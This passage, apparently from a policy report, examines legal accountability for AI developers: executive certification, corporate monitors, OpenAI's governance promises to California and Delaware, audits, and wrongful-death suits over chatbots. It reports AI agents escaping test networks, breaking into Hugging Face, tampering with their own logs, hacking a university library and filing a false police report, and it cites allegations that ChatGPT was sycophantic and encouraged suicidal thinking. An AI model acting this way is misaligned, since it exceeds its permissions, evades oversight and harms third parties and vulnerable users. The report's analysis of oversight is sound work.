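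If Florida wins, Altman may not have to pay the judgment himself. Delaware law would let OpenAI cover it if the company decided that he had acted in good faith, and a finding that he "should have known" is compatible with good faith. An injunction against him would add less than it seems to, because an order against a company already binds officers who know of it. The pressure on Altman comes mostly from having to give evidence under oath about his own decisions, and from the risk of punitive damages for gross negligence, which would be harder for him to pass on.

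Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman in October under its consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. A San Francisco judge had already grouped 13 private suits against the two over suicides and other mental harm, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) also lists up to ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors as defendants. Plaintiffs use such placeholders when they do not yet know who made a decision, and add the names if the company's documents reveal them.

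In May 2026 jurors found that Elon Musk had waited too long to sue OpenAI and its top executives over the company's move away from non-profit status, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*. These were the only claims against OpenAI's leaders to reach a jury, and they did not test whether executives answer personally for harm their companies cause.

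The suits over escaped agents have not named executives. California sued OpenAI, but not Altman, over the Hugging Face incident (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). Four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, but no individuals (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The likely reason is a lack of evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows who decided to run the July test without safeguards. By contrast, Altman promoted ChatGPT in public and is supposed to have approved its features.

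### Whether an executive should have to sign

The main AI laws do not fill this gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place both the duties and the penalties on the developer. The EU's AI Act likewise fines companies. Signatories of the EU's code of practice promise to allocate responsibility for serious risks within the company, including at board level, but nobody faces a personal penalty if that fails.

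California came closer to making executives answer personally in 2024, with a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement that the company was complying. An earlier version would have required the developer to certify this under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed that provision in August, after AI companies had objected to the bill.

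The model for such a signature is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse. The chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company must certify, for each quarterly and annual report, that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the act's requirements faces up to ten years in prison, or up to 20 if the false certification was willful.

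The Sarbanes-Oxley Act was meant to stop chief executives from defending themselves by claiming they knew nothing about fraud at their companies. Its first major test was the prosecution of Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, which had inflated its profits by about $2.7 billion. Although five former chief financial officers testified against him, the jury acquitted him on every count in 2005. Another jury convicted him of bribery the following year. Prosecutors have seldom brought charges under the Act's certification provision since, and no chief executive of a large bank that failed or needed rescue in 2008 was criminally charged with certifying false financial reports.

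The signature may have changed companies' behavior even though there were few prosecutions. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that after 2002 American companies manipulated their profits less through accounting estimates but more by other means, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These methods cost shareholders money but do not make a certificate false. The new audit regulator created in 2002 and the memory of Enron may also explain part of the fall in accounting manipulation.

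Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC requires its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify every quarter that the company's privacy programme meets the settlement's terms, and he faces civil and criminal penalties for a false certificate. In 2023 the FTC accused the company of breaking those terms, but it brought no case against Zuckerberg over his certificates.

AI safety would be harder to certify than financial accounts. Accountants have detailed rules for what a correct report looks like, and outside auditors check the reports. Nobody has comparable rules for a safe model, so it would hardly ever be possible to prove that an executive who swore a model was "reasonably safe" had lied. A certificate would have more force if it covered facts engineers can check, such as that the test network has no route to the internet, that somebody reads the logs every day, or that the company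 has reported every escape it knows of.

Executives would also have to sign earlier than Sarbanes-Oxley requires. Large listed companies have up to 40 days after a quarter ends to file the reports that executives certify, so a certificate covering the escapes that LASST alleges in May and June would have been due around 9 August, a month after the attack on Hugging Face. An executive who had to sign before each hacking test with safeguards switched off would have had to ask about those escapes before the restart on 7 July. If he had signed without asking, prosecutors could have convicted him only if the law also punished reckless certification, which Sarbanes-Oxley does not.

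## What monitors and court-ordered reforms achieved

An executive's certificate deters only if somebody can check it, and prosecutors and judges sometimes place a monitor inside a company to do that. Most monitors have come with a deferred or non-prosecution agreement, but a judge can also impose a monitor on a convicted company as a condition of probation.

### How a monitorship works

According to Gibson Dunn, the Justice Department's recent practice is to have the company nominate three candidates for monitor. The department picks one, or rejects all three and asks for more names. Many monitors are former prosecutors. The company pays the monitor and the monitor's staff.

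The monitor then writes a work plan, which the company can comment on but can't rewrite. The monitor can visit the company's sites, read its records, examine its internal systems and question its employees, and usually does its own testing instead of relying on the company's. The monitor's reports go to the company and the department at the same time, and the public almost never sees them. When the monitor recommends a change, the company must make it within a set time unless it persuades the department that the monitor is wrong. Boeing's 2025 agreement provides for a consultant instead of a monitor, and Boeing can turn down the consultant's advice if it gives a reason. A monitorship usually lasts three years, and the department can end it early.

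A determined monitor can look well beyond the original offence. *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) describes the 2005 agreement between prosecutors and Bristol-Myers Squibb, a drug company charged with conspiracy to commit securities fraud. The monitor could require any step he thought necessary, and senior managers could read his quarterly reports only after the Justice Department had reviewed them. He found an unrelated antitrust offence, and the company dismissed its chief executive.

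The weak points of monitorships are who chooses the monitor and who pays. Todd Haugh, a law professor at Indiana University, and Hui Chen, a compliance adviser, give the worst known example in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Reimagining Corporate Monitorships*. In 2007 Chris Christie, then the federal prosecutor in New Jersey, gave the monitorship of Zimmer Holdings, which makes artificial joints, to the firm of John Ashcroft, his former boss at the Justice Department, without bidding. The firm billed Zimmer $7.5 million in the first five months and between $28 million and $52 million in total. The department has since tightened its selection rules, but Haugh and Chen note that there are still no public standards for monitors' fees.

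### Fewer monitors since 2025

Only 59 of the 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements with listed companies that Gallo and colleagues collected for 2001 to 2019 required a monitor.

Gibson Dunn uses a broader measure, which counts DPAs, NPAs and declinations that require either a monitor or self-reporting by the company. The share was between 59% and 73% each year from 2019 to 2021, then 25% in 2022, 23% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 39% in 2025. There are so few agreements a year that a handful of cases can change the share a lot. The 2025 figure is also weak evidence of outside oversight, because nearly all the companies counted were reporting on themselves. The firm found no new monitor anywhere in the department that year.

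The department's Criminal Division set out its current policy on 12 May 2025. Before imposing a monitor, prosecutors must weigh four things:

- the risk that the company will again commit a crime that significantly affects American interests;
- whether another government body already oversees the company independently;
- how good the company's compliance programme and culture are;
- whether the company can test and update its own controls.

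If prosecutors still want a monitor, they must cap hourly rates, approve a budget for the whole term and keep the cost proportionate to the offence and to the company's size and profits. Matthew Galeotti, who then ran the division, called monitors a "temporary bridge".

The department also ended monitorships that were already under way. In March 2025, two months before it published the policy, it ended both monitorships at Glencore, a commodity trader that had pleaded guilty to bribery and market manipulation in 2022. In September it ended the one at NatWest Markets, a British bank's trading arm, which had been given a monitor after pleading guilty in 2021 to manipulating the market in US government bonds. The case for a monitor there was strong, because some of the manipulation took place while an earlier non-prosecution agreement was in force.

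An AI developer would be a fairly strong candidate for a monitor under the second factor, since no federal agency supervises how it tests its models. But under the leniency policy of March 2026, a case like the Hugging Face intrusion would probably end without a monitor.

### What happens when the monitor leaves

The best evidence on whether monitors work is the study by Gallo and colleagues. They compared the 59 agreements that required a monitor with the 134 that did not. They counted each company's violations of every kind from 2000 to 2019, using Violation Tracker, a database of penalties from 47 federal agencies, and compared how the count changed in the two groups after the agreement. While the monitor was on site, the monitored companies had 18% to 25% fewer violations than the others. After the monitor left, their violations rose back to the level before the agreement.

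The paper's estimate of 8 to 12 fewer violations per company comes from applying the percentage reductions to the average company's total of 46 violations over two decades. That is about 2.3 violations a year, so over a three-year monitorship the same percentages come to between one and two fewer violations.

Prosecutors don't assign monitors at random, which is the main difficulty in measuring their effect. They were more likely to require one when the penalty was large, and 18 to 22 percentage points less likely when the company had reported itself. The result held when monitored companies were matched to similar unmonitored ones, including on the wording of their agreements. The two groups also had similar records before their agreements. The Environmental Protection Agency inspected monitored companies as often as before, which is evidence against the possibility that regulators went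 easier on them.

The measure of violations is harder to defend. Violation Tracker covers cases that ended in a penalty, and a penalty can come years after the conduct. Some of the penalties imposed during a monitor's term must have been for conduct before the monitor arrived, and some of the later ones for conduct during the term. The measure also includes violations that many monitors had no obvious way to prevent, such as unpaid overtime. About 37% of the violations concerned employment and 25% the environment, while 27 of the 59 monitors were appointed in foreign bribery cases.

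Gallo and colleagues think monitors work by changing a company's general attitude to the rules. They scored how executives talked about ethics and compliance when answering investors' questions, and found that the scores improved while the monitor was there and then slipped back. But the executives may only have learned to talk differently. The improvement lasted longer where the monitor had done the job before or served a longer term, which suggests the department's move to shorter terms is a mistake.

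The study also estimates that a monitor directly costs a company about 2% of its net income, and finds that monitored companies went on to produce fewer and less valuable patents, even after the monitor left. A developer would use this finding to argue against a monitor. But for a company whose experiments break into other people's computers, slowing the work somewhat may be the monitor's purpose.

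The study covers large listed companies that avoided conviction, and it counts mostly routine violations. It can't show whether a monitor prevents rare disasters, the main concern with AI.

There is also no agreed way to judge a single monitorship. Haugh and Chen argue that nobody can say whether Ashcroft's firm improved Zimmer, because nobody has defined success. They doubt that it did, because Zimmer got another monitor a few years later for bribing foreign officials, and then another when it broke that agreement. They want monitors to measure employees' behaviour, change something, and measure the behaviour again. They also want a federal office to set the methods, and monitors' pay to depend on results. Such pay would need care, because a monitor who earned more when recorded incidents fell would have a reason not to find any.

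### HSBC's sealed report

HSBC's monitorship was one of the largest, and the monitor's findings are still not public. The bank signed a deferred prosecution agreement in December 2012, paid $1.9 billion for failures involving drug money and sanctions, and accepted a monitor for five years. Michael Cherkasky, a former New York prosecutor, started work as the monitor in July 2013.

In April 2015 the Justice Department filed a short summary of Cherkasky's first annual review of HSBC. He thought that the bank was acting in good faith but moving too slowly, and that its compliance technology was poor. He also reported that senior managers in the American investment bank had resisted a critical internal audit. These findings gave prosecutors grounds to press the bank harder.

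Hubert Moore, an HSBC mortgage customer in Pennsylvania, asked the court for the full report. John Gleeson, the judge who had approved the agreement, had insisted on supervising how the parties carried it out, and in January 2016 he ordered the release of a redacted version. HSBC and the department appealed, arguing that publication would help money launderers and make bank employees less willing to talk to the monitor. In July 2017 a federal appeals court sided with them, holding that the report was not a court document and that a judge has no power to oversee a DPA unless there is some sign that prosecutors behaved improperly. In December 2017 the agreement expired and the department dropped the charges.

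A month later HSBC signed another DPA and paid $101.5 million, because its currency traders had used clients' confidential orders to trade for the bank's own profit. The trades took place in 2010 and 2011, before the monitor arrived, so they don't show that he failed, although critics often cite them as proof. A later British case is better evidence of failure. In December 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority fined HSBC £63.9 million for weaknesses in the systems meant to flag suspicious payments. The weaknesses lasted from 2010 to 2018, which includes the entire monitorship, and they concerned what the monitor was there to fix. The regulator acknowledged that the bank had undertaken a large programme of repairs, and nobody can say how much worse its controls would have been without Cherkasky.

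### PG&E on probation

Unlike HSBC, PG&E, the utility that supplies gas and electricity to much of California, faced a judge with real power over it. In September 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, and killed eight people. In 2016 a jury convicted the company of breaking pipeline safety law and obstructing the investigation. The judge fined it $3 million, the most the law allowed, and in January 2017 put it on probation for five years with a monitor.

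On 8 November 2018, almost two years into the probation, a worn hook broke on a PG&E transmission line that was nearly a century old. The resulting fire destroyed the town of Paradise and became the deadliest in California's history. In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty in a state court to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and was fined about $3.5 million.

The monitor's job had grown out of the pipeline explosion, so it centred on gas and did not include inspecting transmission towers. After the fire, William Alsup, the federal judge who had taken over the case, extended the monitorship to wildfire risk, and it became a much better source of information. The monitor's inspectors found dangerous trees that PG&E's contractors had missed. In 2020 the monitor reported that the company had done little of its extra tree clearing along the power lines ranked most dangerous.

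Acting on the monitor's findings was harder. In January 2019 Judge Alsup proposed that PG&E inspect its whole grid and make it safe before the next fire season. The company said this could cost as much as $150 billion. Alsup settled for ordering it to follow its own wildfire plan and the state's tree-clearance rules, and barred it from paying dividends until it did. A judge can't easily tell whether such an estimate is honest, and PG&E's engineers knew far more about the grid than Alsup did.

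Federal law limits a company's probation to five years. When PG&E's term ran out in January 2022, Alsup wrote that the company remained "a continuing menace to California". By his count, its equipment had started at least 31 wildfires during the probation, killing 113 people.

Climate and drought made those years unusually bad for fires, and the toll might have been higher without the monitor. But PG&E had a conviction, a monitor with inspectors in the field, and an attentive judge who could change its probation terms as he learned more. Few companies seem to have had closer court supervision, yet the worst harm still came from a part of the business that nobody was watching at the time.

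### A monitor inside an AI developer

A monitor at OpenAI or Anthropic would face a worse version of PG&E's problem, because each new model can do things the last one could not. A monitor appointed after the Hugging Face intrusion would naturally concentrate on hacking tests, but the next serious incident might involve agents that do the company's ordinary research, or a model that helps someone make a weapon.

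Some of the monitor's work would be quite simple, such as checking before each test the facts that an executive might have to certify. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, collects the company's own admissions about the July incident. OpenAI admitted that the system it uses to scan its models' reasoning for signs of trouble was not running on the tests in question. It also admitted that its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". A monitor who had read that advice could have challenged it before OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, without needing to understand how the models worked.

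Reading the records would take more skill. No team of lawyers can read what thousands of agents write in real time. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR told Congress many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. So the monitor would have to test the AI systems that do the watching, and check that the logs are complete, since some of the agents in July interfered with their logs.

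Former prosecutors can't monitor an AI developer alone, and most people able to do so work for the developers or for a few small research organisations. OpenAI has begun to work with four of these organisations. On 16 November, the day California sued, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* a pilot that places assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI has written protocols for a secure site, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The pilot could show what access a monitor needs. But OpenAI started it voluntarily and chose the assessors, and the same four organisations would be the obvious candidates if a court wanted an independent monitor. After a year or two inside OpenAI they would know the company well, and a judge would have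 to decide whether they were still independent of it.

Secrecy would be harder to overcome than at HSBC, which could argue that publication would help money launderers. An AI developer could argue that a full account of how its agents escaped would teach other people's agents to do the same, and it would often be right. A court could still order the monitor to publish facts without that risk, such as how many escapes occurred, how long the company took to notice each one, and which recommendations it refused.

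The worst problem may be how slow the process is. HSBC's monitor started seven months after the agreement, and the public saw the first summary of his findings almost two years after that. The attack on Hugging Face was over within days. If a developer can spend several weeks contesting a recommendation with the Justice Department, it will finish the test long before anyone rules on the recommendation. A useful monitor would need the power to stop a test immediately, which the department has not usually granted. In 2025, two states thought they had given nearly that power to a committee of OpenAI's own directors.

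### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2024 and 2025 it wanted to reorganise so that investors could own shares in its business. The attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop it. They used that power to win concessions without having to prove that OpenAI had done anything wrong. On 28 October 2025 Delaware issued a "Statement of No Objection" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025), and California announced that the concessions it had won would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

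The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the state's terms for OpenAI. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the new company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not the interests of shareholders. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. It has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

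In principle this is a permanent monitor with more power than any the Justice Department has appointed, but the record so far is mixed.

| Promise | What is known |
|---|---|
| A second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, within a year | Kept: Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined on 9 September 2026 |
| The committee can delay or stop a release | Used: the chair, Zico Kolter, testified to two formal delays |
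| The committee oversees safety during development | Not known whether it heard about the escapes before the Hugging Face attack |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | No public sign, as of September, of staff dedicated to oversight |
| Senior managers are available to meet the state every quarter and give it timely information | The state says OpenAI withheld details of incidents, even under subpoena |

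When the states announced the deal, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit is some evidence that it now does. He said the committee's requests for more information had delayed other releases too, and that nobody had pushed back. He did not say which models the committee delayed or why.

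The reforms did less to separate the two boards. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the deal, lists 11 directors on the Foundation's board, and all but Kolter and Christiano also sit on the company's board. Nine directors are therefore supposed to oversee a board they belong to. The memorandum allows this, so the critics' complaint is in effect that the states asked for too little.

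The Hugging Face attack was the first hard test of the arrangement. The committee clearly had authority over it, since its remit includes the development of models as well as their release. But the memorandum does not require anyone to tell the committee when something goes wrong. The committee's members are part-time directors, and if OpenAI's staff did not tell them in June that agents were reaching the internet, they had no way of finding out. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack.

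The state's own rights have a similar gap. OpenAI must warn the attorney general before the committee's authority changes materially, and 21 days before the Foundation agrees to certain other changes, such as a sale of control or a move out of California. The state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review those transactions, but not to review a safety incident. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach and sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court. In spring 2026 a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to evaluate whether OpenAI's governance and its adherence to the deal provided independent oversight, according to the Economic Security Project.

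OpenAI has meanwhile narrowed another promise. Its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy, covers models used only internally and provides for halting development at critical levels of capability. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain points out that the newer document leaves out the halt and applies largely to models released to outsiders. OpenAI's possible fines under SB 53 depend partly on its published framework, so if that document barely covers internal tests, the $80 million maximum calculated earlier for its losses of control would be lower.

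### What California now wants from a judge

California Attorney General Bonta's November lawsuit seeks a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, something his agreement with the company the previous year did not include. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes protections from its models while experimenting on them, and that it broke its own internal policies. The state is also suing the OpenAI Foundation, which it had relied on to keep the company safe.

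If California wins, the wording of the order will matter more than its breadth. An order to test models safely would invite years of argument about what is safe, and a judge cannot hold a company in contempt of an order that vague. Specific duties are easier to enforce, such as having someone present who can stop a test, or reporting any escape to the state within a day. But these duties go out of date, and the judge would have to revise them, as Alsup did with PG&E. An order can also fail because nobody checks whether the company is complying, as Facebook's breach of its 2012 privacy order showed. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a judge appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes charge of some part of a business, where that is necessary to stop an unlawful practice, so the judge could probably appoint a monitor instead, who would answer to the court.

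### Independent audits

Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly audits from 2028, a cheaper check than a monitor. Auditors don't stay on site or order changes, but the audits also cover companies that haven't been caught doing anything wrong, and they don't stop after three years.

Audits work badly when the company being audited controls the auditor. Facebook's 2012 order required an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica held its users' data.

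The best evidence on how to get accurate reports from monitors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment there with 473 plants. Ordinarily, each plant chose and paid its auditor, and the auditors kept reporting readings just below the legal limit. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people re-measure some readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

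The risk that a model will escape is harder to measure than smoke, and auditors of AI will argue about methods for years. They can still check plain facts, such as whether a log exists or whether a test network was sealed. The Gujarat result suggests they will report those facts more honestly if the state assigns them and a common fund pays them. But if Illinois's auditors check developers only against the developers' own published frameworks, a company like OpenAI could pass every year without an auditor ever looking at a test like the one in July.

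## Whether victims can make a developer pay

An audit may prevent another incident, but people who have already been hurt have to sue for compensation. Unlike a regulator seeking a penalty, they have to prove that the company caused their particular loss.

### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant suing for negligence must prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. In a product liability case, the claimant must prove a defect, such as a dangerous design or a missing warning, instead of carelessness.

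This difference matters a great deal in California, where most of the AI cases are. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's Supreme Court held that once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer holds the records of what it tested and which safer versions it rejected, so the rule puts the burden on the side with the evidence. In a negligence case, the claimant has to find those records and explain them to a jury.

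People who lose income but suffer no injury or property damage generally cannot recover it through a negligence claim, however strong their proof. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied that rule to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents from their homes. If an AI agent shut down a payment network, most of the damage would be lost income of this kind. The network's owner could sue, but thousands of shops that lost a day's sales probably could not.

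Contracts limit recovery further. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at $500 million and sued. CrowdStrike said its contract with Delta limited its liability to single-digit millions. In 2025 a Georgia judge let part of the case proceed on a theory of gross negligence, to which such limits often don't apply.

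Other victims of AI agents have hardly any loss to claim. The November complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other non-profits describes agents that, unprompted, tried to hack a university's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. These incidents are alarming, but damages for the staff time spent on them would be trivial.

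### The suits by bereaved families

Families who blame a chatbot for a death have suffered a serious loss and usually have a record of the conversations. Megan Garcia filed the first such suit in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. She sued the company, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed their technology.

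In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The trial was due in November 2026, but in January Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. The settlement means no appeals court will review Conway's ruling, so it remains the view of a single trial judge.

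Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They allege that OpenAI could have stopped Adam's conversations with ChatGPT, because it already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If so, a safer design was available, which is often the hardest part of a defect case to prove.

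Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. Fortune (2025) reported that they accuse OpenAI, as Florida later did, of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". Families have since sued over other kinds of death, including a student's overdose after ChatGPT allegedly recommended a mixture of drugs (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026)) and the death of a woman with epilepsy for whom ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing her medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

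The courts have been slow with these cases. In February 2026 a judge joined 12 of them, including the Raines', and halted them until the court assigned a judge to manage them, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI supported the move, and Matthew Raine opposed it. The new judge, Ethan Schulman, did not approve a leadership team of plaintiffs' lawyers until August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

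By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that, 15 months after the Raines sued, families still don't know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Nine state courts will also consider many of the same claims in suits by state governments (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), so the rulings may well conflict.

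### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI's best precedent may be a 1991 case about two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher was not liable to the readers. But the court also suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be a product.

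The families avoid the mushroom case by suing over ChatGPT's design rather than the ideas it expressed. They point to a memory that stores intimate details, a manner that imitates human empathy, and a tendency to agree with whatever the user says. The epilepsy case fits this approach less well because the harm came from the content of the advice, much as it did in the mushroom case.

The litigation over social media suggests that the families can still claim negligence if they lose on this point. In 2023 a Los Angeles judge rejected product liability claims against the platforms but allowed negligence claims. In March 2026 a jury there found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used them since childhood, and awarded her about $6 million. With only a negligence claim, though, the families would lose some advantages. California lets juries in strict product liability cases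 hear about safety improvements made after the injury, but generally excludes them as proof of negligence. OpenAI has added several such improvements since the Raines sued, including parental controls and a system that estimates users' ages.

Courts have often treated a person's decision to end their life as a separate cause of death that relieves everyone else of liability. In 1988 California's Supreme Court held that a church's counsellors owed no duty to send a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist. OpenAI can cite that case. It has also argued that Adam Raine broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The families allege that ChatGPT not only failed to help but encouraged the thoughts that led to the deaths.

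Causation would be difficult to prove even without these precedents. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations that showed signs of suicidal planning. Many of them must have been in danger before they opened the app. A jury can read the transcript, but it also has to decide what the person would have done without the chatbot.

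When a user kills someone else, the main issue is what the company could have foreseen. Victims of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University have sued OpenAI. The company replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI also argues chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information.

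That defence is weaker in the case of Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia where a shooter attacked a school in February 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reports that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but had not told the authorities. If the families prove this, OpenAI cannot easily argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger. It can still dispute whether the law requires a company to report its customers to the police.

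A third kind of killing raises both problems. Fortune (2025) reported that the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, is suing OpenAI and Microsoft because ChatGPT allegedly intensified her son's delusions about her before he killed her and himself. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that a federal judge refused in April to pause a related case while the state courts deal with theirs. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

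Free speech may be the defence with the widest effect, because it could protect a chatbot's words even if they caused harm. Character.AI argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output. Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. In 1997 another federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but only after the publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it meant to help murderers. Nobody accuses OpenAI of that, so the families have a better chance if a court treats the way ChatGPT talks as a design choice rather than as speech.

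A developer can also try to keep a claim out of court. OpenAI's terms send most disputes with American users to private arbitration and bar class actions. In September 2025, a Texas mother told senators that Character.AI had pushed her into arbitration and claimed that it owed at most $100, which the company denied. Such clauses are weakest against minors, who can usually cancel their contracts, and bystanders hurt by an AI agent, who never agreed to any terms. A company that is not a party to the contract may also be unable to enforce the clause. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge refused to send ChatGPT users' antitrust claims against Microsoft to arbitration.

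If OpenAI eventually paid $10 million in each of the 33 cases, the total would be $330 million, or about two and a half days of revenue at $50 billion a year. But the suits seem to have influenced the companies well before any judgment. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations in November 2025. Senators, regulators and journalists were pressing the companies at the same time, so the changes can't be credited to the lawsuits alone, though much of the evidence those critics used came from the lawsuits.

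### Why authors got paid first

The largest payment by an AI developer so far has gone to authors and publishers, not to anyone who was physically hurt. Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but not build a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies. By September Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 works.

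The authors who sued Anthropic had much less to prove than the bereaved families do. Anthropic's own files showed which books it had downloaded. Copyright law let the authors claim $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, without proving their losses. The copying was the same for every author, so Alsup could certify a single class action. But each death raises its own questions about what the person was told and why they acted, and a court can't decide those for a whole class at once.

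Anthropic could have owed between about $362 million and about $72 billion for the 482,000 works if it had lost at trial. The company had just raised money at a valuation of $183 billion, and its revenue was running at about $5 billion a year. The settlement cost it roughly 30% of a year's revenue but less than 1% of its value.

Developers may not learn much about safety from the payment, because Anthropic could avoid a repeat of it by buying its books. But the payment does suggest a way to make smaller harms expensive. If a law set damages at, say, $10,000 for each computer that an AI agent entered without permission, victims would not have to prove their losses, and suing would be worth a lawyer's time. California already sets damages of roughly $100 to $800 per person for data breaches. But consumers can claim them only from the business that failed to protect their data, so after an intrusion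 like the one in July, they would be suing the platform that the agents broke into, not the agents' developer.

### What happened to Purdue's victims

Mass claims can produce very large sums when the harm is widespread and the evidence of wrongdoing is strong, as the opioid litigation showed. Purdue Pharma began selling the painkiller OxyContin in 1996 and told doctors that it was less addictive than other opioids. In 2007 its affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading doctors. Three executives also pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers, and together they and the company paid about $635 million.

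Purdue kept marketing the drug after the pleas, and in 2020 it pleaded guilty to further federal crimes. The Sackler family, who owned the company, learned from the 2007 case that large claims might follow. According to the Supreme Court, the family took less than 15% of Purdue's revenue each year before the pleas and as much as 70% afterwards. The withdrawals totaled about $11 billion, some of which went on taxes. Much of the money had already left the company when thousands of local governments and victims sued, and Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019.

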